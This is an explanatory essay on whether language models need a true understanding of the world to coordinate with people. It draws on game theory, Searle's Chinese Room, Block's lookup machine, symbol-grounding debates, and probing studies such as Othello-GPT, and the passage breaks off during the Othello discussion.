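# Whether AI systems must understand the world to solve social coordination problems

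## The question and the argument behind it

A social coordination problem is a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose, and people can miss an outcome that they would all prefer but that no one can bring about alone. *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, gives the example of group work that succeeds only if everyone contributes. If one member finds out that others have left to do something else, her own effort would be wasted, so she leaves too, and the work fails even though every member wanted it done. Members' doubts about each other are enough to cause this, even if no one is lazy or selfish.

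Many everyday arrangements have this structure. In *Convention (an excerpt on coordination and higher-order expectations)* (2016), which reprints the opening of a 1969 book, the philosopher David Lewis counts the use of language among them, because speakers gain by using words as their listeners do. Researchers now test AI systems in coordination problems as players that must match their choices with people or with one another, as predictors of what people will do, and as mediators between people. Most of these systems are language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. A common objection is that they do not understand the world, and that any system without this understanding will eventually fail at dealing with people.

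### Coordination games and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists write such situations as small tables. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists both players' payoffs, with the row player's first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. One can find the equilibria by checking in each cell whether either player would do better by switching alone.

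The simplest case is a pure matching game. Two friends have agreed to meet but have lost phone contact, and each must go to either the café or the station.

| | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three equilibria: both friends go to the café, both go to the station, or each tosses a coin to choose. If they toss coins, they miss each other half the time, and each expects a payoff of 1/2. The friends have no conflict of interest, but the payoffs give them no reason to prefer one meeting place to the other. Something outside the payoff table has to settle the choice, such as a focal point, which is an option that stands out to both of them.

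In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both options look good, but hunting stag is riskier. The numbers here come from *The Stag Hunt*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag, since a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 4 to 2. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, since a hunter who switched to stag would drop from 1 to 0. A hunter's best choice depends on the probability *p* that the other hunts stag. Hunting stag has an average payoff of 4*p*, and hunting hare has an average payoff of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so stag is better when *p* is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 a hunter is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 1/3. The group work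 that collapsed is a stag hunt in which somebody's estimate of *p* fell below the threshold.

In the battle of the sexes, the players also disagree about where to coordinate. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one would rather go to a concert and the other to a match.

| | Concert | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Match** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Again both matching cells are equilibria, but each player prefers a different one. In the random equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet four times in nine, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get if they always met at the other's favourite.

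The prisoner's dilemma looks similar on paper but poses a different difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to make the game accessible to psychologists. With convenient numbers, the game works as follows.

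| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other does, receiving 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. A perfect forecast of the other player's move would solve the matching game, but it would change nothing here because the obstacle is the players' incentives. Changing the payoffs would help, for example through an enforceable contract.

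Repetition blurs this distinction. Suppose that after every round there is a two-in-three chance of another, so a game lasts three rounds on average. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Two conditional cooperators expect 9 each, and two constant defectors expect 3 each. When a constant defector meets a conditional cooperator, the defector expects 7 and the cooperator 2. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, with the same threshold of 1/3 as before. Since most dealings between people recur, predicting others matters in many situations that look at first like pure conflicts of incentive.

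### Language models and agents

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, P(token*ᵢ* | token₁, …, token*ᵢ*₋₁). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to reduce a loss, normally the average of −log P over the tokens that actually came next. The loss is large where the model gave a low probability to what the writer wrote.

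Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in making a chatbot. Pretraining on text and code, often trillions of words, produces a base model that continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then further adjusts the model's weights using examples of good responses to prompts and human rankings of the model's answers. Developers also train the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before answering.

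A language model on its own only produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, databases and other software. A program reads part of the model's output as a command (search for this, send that message, choose this row), carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model as new text. This cycle repeats until the task is done. Philosophers dispute how much agency this amounts to, but a system can play a coordination game as long as its choices take effect and it can respond to what the other players do.

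By 2026 these systems were very capable. Millière and Buckner report that leading models had matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and that they reliably passed short, controlled Turing tests, in which a person converses by text and guesses whether the partner is human. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that they had also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Millière and Buckner also describe failures on trivial variations of easy puzzles, but the experiments they cite date from 2023 and 2024 and are a poor guide to the newest models' errors.

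None of this is much evidence about coordination. Keller and Eisenmann describe a benchmark question as having a single correct response fixed in advance, but in the matching game the correct response is whatever the other player is about to choose.

### The argument and three replies

The doubt about language models can be put as an argument in four steps.

1. Solving social coordination problems requires anticipating people, and the consequences of actions, in unfamiliar situations.
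2. Anticipating these things requires a true understanding of the world.
3. Language models lack such an understanding.
4. So language models cannot solve social coordination problems reliably.

The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably", which here means continuing to perform well in unfamiliar, rare and adversarial cases. A high average on one test does not establish this. The conclusion follows if "understanding" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3. If premise 2 is plausible only for a loose sense of the word (keeping track of what is going on) and premise 3 only for a strict one (grasping the world as a person does), the argument fails.

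The games give premise 1 some support. In each of the coordination games, the best choice depends on an expectation about the other player that the payoffs don't provide. The restriction to unfamiliar situations matters because in familiar ones a player can copy an established convention. Driving on the same side of the road as everyone else, for example, requires no subtle prediction.

Premise 2 usually rests on the thought that memorised patterns fail in unfamiliar conditions. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes how Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, looks for a world model, a stable framework that lets a system generalise and reason in such conditions. Vafa and his colleagues trained a model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99 per cent of the time, but the map implied by its answers contained invented roads and jumps across Central Park. The model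 was trained only on directions, so the result does not carry over directly to a general language model, but it does show that high average accuracy can hide an incoherent picture of the world. The common view behind premise 3, which the Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen states in the same article, is that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not.

One objection to the conclusion is that coordination needs less than understanding. Perhaps habits, conventions and a good sense of what most people do are enough, in which case premise 1 or premise 2 is false. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist interviewed for the Gazette article, expects specialised models to help find cures for rare diseases even if they do not know what disease is. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes how BERT, an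 early language model, came close to human performance at judging which of two statements fits an argument. Other researchers then noticed that particular words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. So a system can do well without understanding on a task that seems to demand it, but may then fail when the circumstances change. Anyone who makes this objection has to show that the cues people use to coordinate are more reliable than the ones BERT used.

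Others deny premise 3 and hold that language models do understand. Keller and Eisenmann defend the possibility by attacking two assumptions behind the usual dismissal. The first is that a simple training objective can produce only simple processing. They point out that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet has produced territorial defence and social bonds. The second assumption is that a system either has a cognitive capacity at the human level or lacks it altogether, so that any failure a human would not make proves the system lacks it. Millière and Buckner make a point similar to the first objection. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, predicting tokens is all a model can do. These objections to the usual dismissal are good, but they leave open whether any given model understands anything.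 Keller and Eisenmann claim only that it is premature to rule this out.

The remaining reply accepts that language models lack human understanding but denies that the job requires it, since a different kind might be enough. Mitchell and Krakauer take this idea seriously. They cite AlphaZero and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for chess and for predicting protein structures, as cases where something like an alien intuition produces superhuman predictions, and they suggest that AI may have produced new modes of understanding, each suited to different problems. But chess and proteins are favourable examples. How a protein folds doesn't depend on how a machine predicts it. In the matching game, a machine will fail to meet its partner if the place that seems obvious to it isn't the one that seems obvious to people. A different kind of understanding would be enough for coordination only if it included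 an accurate picture of what seems obvious to people.

### How researchers divided

Mitchell and Krakauer's article, published in March 2023, is now best read as history, since the systems under discussion then were GPT-3, PaLM and the first ChatGPT. They write that until a few years earlier, AI researchers had generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way humans do. Language models ended that agreement. One camp cited the models' fluent text and benchmark scores as evidence that they truly understood language and could reason in a general way, if not yet at the human level. The other held that the models had learned the form of language from text but not its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt the sensation. On this view, people who credited the models with understanding were showing the Eliza effect, named after a simple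 1960s chatbot whose users believed that it understood them.

Mitchell and Krakauer cited a survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, to show how evenly the field had split. In May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked specialists in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed. (Mitchell and Krakauer give the number of respondents as 480, which is how many completed the survey, but the percentages cover only the 327 who had recently published in the field's main venues.) Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images or other non-textual data. It also varied by place, from 61 per cent in the United States to 31 per cent in Europe, which suggests that opinion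 did not depend on the evidence alone.

Later figures appear more favourable to AI systems but are hard to compare with the earlier ones. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several disciplines between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36 per cent marked language understanding as something that current systems lack, and Højer and colleagues read this as a change since 2022. However, the earlier question concerned what some model could do in principle, while the later one asked people to tick what existing systems lacked, and not ticking a box is weaker than affirming that a machine understands. In the same survey, only 29 per cent agreed that current systems were intelligent.

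The dispute continues. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), a short commentary on the value of these models for linguistics, challenges Bender and Hanna's claim, made the same year, that the models "only manipulate the form of language". The disagreement may be partly about the word "understand". Michael and colleagues deliberately left it undefined and told respondents to use the definition they preferred, so the even split in responses may reflect different opinions about machines or different uses of the word.

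## What it means to understand

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it understands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell such disagreements from disputes about the facts. The first step is to put the question in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target of its understanding. S may be language models in general, one trained model, the same model with internet access, or a model and its user together. T may be as narrow as English syntax or as broad as a person. If two friends trying to meet must each guess whether to go to the café or the station, T could be the payoff table, the town or the other friend. A language model might understand the payoff table perfectly, but this would not help it much, because the difficulty is in predicting where the friend will go.

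We also have to specify what relation between S and T the word "understand" describes. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together, but they disagree about what this seeing consists in. On a model-based account, it consists in having a world model or some other set of internal representations and processes. On an ability-based account, it consists in being able to do things such as predict, explain and solve problems across a range of cases. Either account can carry extra requirements. An etiological requirement is that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right kind of contact with T. A phenomenological requirement is that the system must have certain conscious experiences. Chen and colleagues do not choose between these options, and they think several senses of the word may be legitimate.

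### A table and an equation

Their main example has two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite list of observations and returns the distance recorded for that time. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws as *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It returns 4.9 metres for one second, 19.6 for two and 44.1 for three. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76. EQUATION can do worse on times in LOOK-UP's list because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls.

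On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better despite its lower score, because it contains the relation between time and distance, including gravity's role, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. But containing the right model may not be enough for understanding. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who often misapplies it, and we might hesitate to say this person understands the law. Researchers also have to use indirect evidence to infer what a system represents, and their methods can be unreliable.

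On an ability-based account, which system understands more depends on which performance counts. If only the test score counts, LOOK-UP understands more, by 83 per cent to 76. But LOOK-UP gives no answer for a time missing from its list, while EQUATION still does. Suppose, for simplicity, that LOOK-UP is right about every listed time and no others, and that EQUATION is right in 76 per cent of cases, listed or not. LOOK-UP then scores higher on any test where more than 76 per cent of the questions are about listed times. If only half are, it scores 50 per cent to EQUATION's 76. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers usually treat a benchmark as evidence of some broader ability, and EQUATION is ahead on the broader ability. Similarly, a system that coordinates by recalling what people did before can have the best average score as long as most situations repeat.

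The optional requirements are less useful for comparing the two programs. If somebody filled the table by measuring real falls, LOOK-UP has a direct historical connection to falling objects, but it would be generous to say that it understands gravity on this basis. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, although its formula is good evidence that measurements of the world shaped it too. A person who required the right history could therefore favour either program, depending on how they assumed each was made. Requiring conscious experience doesn't readily rank the two, since presumably neither has any.

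### What if things had been different?

Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's proposal that understanding how things are connected ultimately means being able to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Suppose the object fell on the Moon, where *g* is about 1.6. The formula then gives 3.2 metres after two seconds instead of 19.6. LOOK-UP contains no quantity that anyone could change to get this answer. EQUATION contains *g* but accepts only a time as its input, so a programmer would have to change *g* by hand. Because EQUATION has a structure that supports the answer but cannot yet give it, a model-based account would credit it with more understanding here than a strict ability-based account would.

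In a coordination problem, many of these questions are about people. Where would she go if the café were closed? Would she expect me to know that it was closed? A record of past meetings doesn't contain the answer to either question unless something similar has happened before. One sensible reading of the claim that anticipating people in unfamiliar situations requires understanding is that it requires the ability to answer such questions. Researchers can test for this ability by changing the situation and checking whether a system's expectations change in the right way.

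The phrase "true understanding" also raises the question of whether the representations behind someone's understanding have to be true. Non-factivists, who deny this, point out that scientists rely on idealisations such as frictionless planes and ideally rational agents. These help people understand real things although nothing exactly like them exists. Factivists reply that the inaccurate part of a helpful idealisation is not what provides the understanding. For example, EQUATION describes a fall without air. A non-factivist can say that the simplified formula itself gives understanding, while a factivist can credit the part that correctly relates time, distance and gravity.

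The games in the previous section are idealisations as well. The stag hunt helps to explain why group work collapses, even though few members of a group calculate average payoffs. But a system that assumed people follow the calculation exactly would sometimes predict their behaviour wrongly. A better standard for a coordinator is that its errors should not affect the choices it has to make. Demanding that it have no false representations at all seems too strict, since physicists could not meet that standard either.

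The argument that language models cannot coordinate reliably because they lack "true understanding" therefore depends on what that term means. On a model-based reading, a system truly understands people if its internal structure corresponds to how they think and act and guides its choices. Proponents must then show that reliable coordination requires such a structure and, by looking inside language models, that they lack it. On an ability-based reading, true understanding is roughly the ability to anticipate people in both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Reliable coordination then almost trivially requires understanding, but the claim that language models lack understanding comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it needs experimental support.

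Requiring a certain history or experience for understanding, which makes it easier to deny that language models understand, also makes it harder to explain why they should fail at coordination. The explanation would have to show why a system with the same internal workings as one that understands, but a different history or no experiences, would choose a worse meeting place.

### The Chinese Room

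The best-known argument that a program cannot understand comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. The program contained general information about what happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger.

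Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The argument can be set out in five steps.

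1. The man in the room does what a computer does when it runs the program.
2. His answers are as good as those of a native speaker of Chinese.
3. He does not understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers.

Searle argued that a program has only syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, and no semantics, because nothing in it connects the symbols to what they mean. But he regarded the brain as a machine that understands because of its particular causal powers, and he allowed that an artificial device with equivalent powers could understand too.

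According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. If someone insists that the man now has two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

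The memorising step is not decisive, because Searle infers that the system does not understand from the fact that it is part of a man who does not. A part can have properties that the whole lacks, as a heavy book can have light pages. His stronger objection is that the systems reply gives no reason, apart from the good answers, to think that the system understands. Those answers will be enough for anyone who already holds an ability-based account, but others will also need to know something about how the system produces them.

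In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so its symbols have causal connections to the world. Searle first notes that this concedes his main point, that handling symbols is not enough by itself for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match.

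Nonzero's newsletter essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models have since refuted Searle because they have a kind of semantics. During training, a model assigns each word a long list of numbers, which acts as a position in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The essay illustrates this with two dimensions, lethality and speed, though real models use thousands. A rattlesnake at (8, 3) is about 3.2 units from a scorpion at (5, 2) and 7.3 from a tiger at (10, 10). Searle could answer that the man in the room might do all this arithmetic without suspecting that it had to do with animals. The essay adds that models connected to image recognition can identify an apple held up to a camera, but this is close to the robot reply, which Searle had already considered. The essay does show that a program's rules need not resemble the simple shape-matching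 that makes the room so persuasive.

If Searle is right, his argument supports the claim that language models lack understanding, but it weakens the claim that coordination requires it. Suppose a Chinese speaker passes in a note asking whether to meet at the café or the station. The thought experiment stipulates that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he names a place that a native speaker might well name, although he does not know that he has named a place. Searle compares a simulation of understanding to a simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. A simulated decision to meet at the café is different, because if the machine names the café and goes there, the two parties really do meet.

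However, Searle stipulated that the room succeeds, so he did not have to show that anyone could write rules that handle a stranger's choices in unfamiliar conditions. The room shows at most that coordination without understanding is conceivable, and leaves open whether it is achievable.

### Block's machine and its size

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block raised a different problem for ability-based accounts. He considered the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type within an hour and in which at least one party made sense. The list would be finite because English has a finite number of words. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might choose those Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

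When someone types sentence A, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. When the person types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and again prints what comes next. It would respond sensibly for the whole hour, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who thought of them.

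Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, though these need not be human processes. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if we had traded with them and enjoyed their films, and then discovered that their psychology worked quite differently from ours. His argument therefore allows that an AI system might coordinate through a different kind of understanding. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, defends a behavioural view by arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This defence works only if the machine's behaviour has some defect, but Block designed the machine to give a sensible reply to everything.

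A more obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take a hundred sentences, so there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and that a merely logically possible machine is enough to refute it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid this kind of exponential explosion. Block answers that anyone who adds this condition to the definition of intelligence has accepted that internal processes matter.

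Block's reply works for a question about concepts, but the size of the table matters for questions about real machines. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives a comparable figure for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full statistical description of ten-word sequences could require 10⁵⁰ numbers. Neural networks avoid storing all these numbers by learning a function that also assigns probabilities to sequences absent from their training data. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are literal versions of Block's machine, since the models can memorise only a limited amount and can produce text that was not in their training data.

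Social situations multiply in the same way. If fifty yes-or-no facts could each affect where people will meet, there are 2⁵⁰ possible situations, or about 10¹⁵, and nobody could record the right choice for each. A real system that kept coordinating well across a wide and changing range of them would have to use some regularity that connects the cases. This is a good reason not to dismiss sustained success as retrieval, but it does not show that the system understands, because the regularity might be shallow and hold only near the training examples. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated form of scepticism similar to this, according to which language models can interpolate between familiar cases but do not reliably extrapolate to cases unlike any in their training.

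Block's machine would also have no information about events after its programmers finished their work. This weakness matters more for coordination than for a test of intelligence. Block suggests that the programmers could simulate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years. Such a man might converse brilliantly, but he would judge poorly where people now expect to meet, unless someone told him during the conversation.

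In other respects coordination is the easier test. Block describes a player who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He points out that the player is only echoing the intelligence of others. A newcomer who goes where she has seen everyone else go is also echoing others, but she has solved her coordination problem.

### Connecting words to things

Symbol grounding is the problem of how words get connected to what they are about. In Stevan Harnad's 1990 version, as Millière and Buckner explain it, nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more words. A person who knew no Chinese could look up word after word in a Chinese dictionary without ever connecting any of them to an object. A language model that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

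In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is very good at detecting statistical patterns but has never seen the islands or anything on them. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

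The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a catapult she has invented for throwing coconuts, it may reply convincingly by congratulating her. But then a bear attacks, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus does not know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot work out a useful reply.

1. The meaning of an expression lies in its relation to something outside language, in particular to what speakers intend to communicate.
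2. The octopus has access only to the expressions.
3. Patterns among expressions do not reveal this relation.
4. So the octopus cannot learn what the expressions mean, however long it listens.
5. A language model that learns only from text is in the octopus's position.
6. So it cannot learn meaning either.

The following year, Bender and three co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that combine words according to how likely they are to occur together, without regard to meaning. The phrase became common shorthand for the view that language models do not understand.

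Searle and Block imagined machines that perform perfectly and denied that the machines understood or were intelligent. Bender and Koller predict a failure of performance, so their story more directly supports the claim that language models will coordinate unreliably. But this prediction does not follow from their claim about meaning alone. The octopus in their story has overheard only two people. If it had overheard millions of people discussing bears, sticks and narrow escapes, it might send good advice without knowing what a bear was. Only experiments can show whether their prediction about performance is right.

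It also matters whether the islanders are coordinating their words or their actions in the physical world. If they win a game by naming the same fruit, the octopus needs only to predict which word will come down the cable, which it has had plenty of practice doing. But if they must light signal fires at the same time, and fog has covered one island since morning, the octopus cannot take the fog into account until somebody mentions it.

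One group of replies appeals to causal history. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to something through a chain of uses leading back to it. A person who knows almost nothing about Napoleon, or has mostly false beliefs about him, can still refer to him because she belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Millière and Buckner describe how Mandelkern and Linzen extended this idea to language models in 2024. The models learn from text written by people who were connected to bears and coconuts, and may inherit that connection.

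Kripke, however, required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that being designed to reproduce patterns of use can play the same role as this intention, and others drop the requirement. A related problem is that models seem able to introduce new names, for instance for parts of a picture they have made from typed characters, and what these names refer to cannot be inherited from training data.

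If this reply succeeds, it refutes the claim that a model's words are meaningless, but it doesn't show that the octopus can help the islander. The octopus's advice could still be useless even though its word "bear" would refer to bears.

The reply based on inferential role is more relevant to coordination. On this view, which Piantadosi and Hill applied to language models in 2022, a concept gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts. They note that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world. Text contains much evidence about these connections, so a model could learn them without seeing anything. The view faces serious objections. If meaning depends on the whole network, changing one connection might alter every meaning in it, and it is uncertain whether statistical associations between words amount to inferences.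 But a system that could get from "bear" to "dangerous" and then to "keep it at a distance" would have something the islander could use, whether or not it counted as meaning.

A third reply is to give the system more than text. Bender and Koller's argument concerns models that learn only from linguistic form, and many current systems also train on images or act through software tools. Chen and colleagues describe tools, captioned images and human feedback as ways of connecting a system causally to the world. Searle would regard all of these as more symbols, but they can correct a coordinator's mistakes that text would leave in place. For example, a system that learns that two friends went to different places has evidence against its own expectations, whether or not it understands what its symbols mean. A later section discusses how much a system can learn about the world without senses.

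A system's history affects its success only through what it leaves behind in the system, so the right history does not guarantee better predictions. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through a series of conversations. It has never met another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. If the two women would behave alike, the system would predict both equally well, even though some people may say it understands only Alex. The effect of history can still be large. For example, Chen and colleagues describe "model collapse", in which repeated training on the output of models makes performance fail because the connection to the original data is lost. A coordinator whose data came from people with outdated habits would have a milder version of this problem.

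### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is about intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about something, and mentions consciousness only in passing. He later described the argument as covering both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's way of linking the two might hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could be conscious without understanding any natural language.

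According to Chen and colleagues, earlier philosophers of understanding tended to dismiss the idea that understanding requires consciousness, but some recent ones take it more seriously. One argument for the idea concerns imagination. Someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still seem to understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Another concerns emotions. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter, "You don't know what love is," she means that her daughter lacks an experience, not vocabulary. An argument against the idea is that people often feel that they understand something when they do not, so the feeling of understanding cannot be understanding itself.

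The Nonzero essay proposes setting consciousness aside because nobody can tell whether a machine has it. It defines understanding as information processing functionally comparable to the processing that is critical to understanding in the human brain. This makes the question easier to investigate but ties understanding to the way humans do it, so Block's Martians might fail the test even though their journals are excellent.

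One way consciousness could matter to coordination is that it might be necessary for building an accurate model of other people. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that experiencing love is the only way to build an internal model of it, although they add that the understanding would then consist of the model, not the experience. If experience is necessary, a system without it would misjudge how people in love behave, and experiments could reveal its errors. If a system can build an equally good model from what people have written about love, its lack of experience will not affect its predictions.

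Consciousness could also matter because of what people believe about the machine. Chen and colleagues cite research on an "artificial empathy paradox", where expressions of empathy lose their perceived value once the recipient recognises that an AI system produced them. They suggest that performance may matter most when an AI system is a tool, but that its history and experience plausibly matter more when it is a social partner such as a therapist, teacher or companion. A system that coordinates with people can be both. In the stag hunt, suppose a hunter thinks that a machine cannot really understand what they have agreed, and puts the chance that it will hunt stag at one in four. She hunts hare, because this is below the threshold of one in three. A machine that kept the agreement would then catch nothing, even if it had understood her perfectly.

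## What language models represent about the world

On a model-based account, whether a system understands something depends on what is inside it, and neural networks are unusually easy to inspect. Researchers can record every number a network computes, change any of them and run it again. It is harder to work out what the numbers represent. The clearest results come from small networks that are similar in design to language models but trained on game moves or street directions instead of ordinary text. Researchers know exactly how the game works or how the streets are laid out, so they can check the network against those facts.

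### Tracking a state and predicting a change

A world model can track the current state of an environment, such as the corner a taxi has reached, by computing it from everything that has happened so far: *s* = φ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ). It can also use the current state and an action to predict the next state, such as where the taxi will be after a left turn: *s*′ = δ(*s*, *a*).

A system can track the current state of the world without being able to predict what will follow from it, and vice versa. A passenger watching the dot on a phone's map knows where the taxi is but may not know where the next turn leads, while a street atlas shows where every turn leads but not where the taxi is. Two friends trying to meet need both abilities. Each has to keep track of facts, such as that the café has closed and the other is already on the tram, and predict where the other will go when she finds the door locked.

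### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. A probe tests whether this vector contains a particular piece of information. For example, to find out whether a network trained on a board game represents whether a certain square is occupied, researchers can collect activation vectors from thousands of positions and label each one "occupied" or "empty". They then look for weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w** · **x** + *b* is positive for the occupied cases and negative for the empty ones, and test the result on new positions. This is a linear probe, which divides the space of activation vectors with a flat surface. Non-linear probes are small neural networks that can find more complex patterns.

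A successful probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the child's hand, but the hand does not use that information. A probe can also detect the wrong thing. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) warn that a probe meant to detect politicians may learn to detect politics in general if researchers choose the comparison examples badly.

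An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers keep the input the same but change part of the activation vector, for instance so that it represents the square as empty, and then let the network continue its computation. If the network then makes a move that is legal only on the board the changed vector represents, it must have been using that part of the vector.

### A board that the network never saw

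In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a disc that was black three moves ago may now be white. Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5", without ever giving it the rules or showing it a board.

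The network learned to name legal moves reliably. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the researchers removed all games that opened with C5, about a quarter of the possible ones, from its training data, and the network still named legal moves reliably in such games. It therefore could not have been recalling those games.

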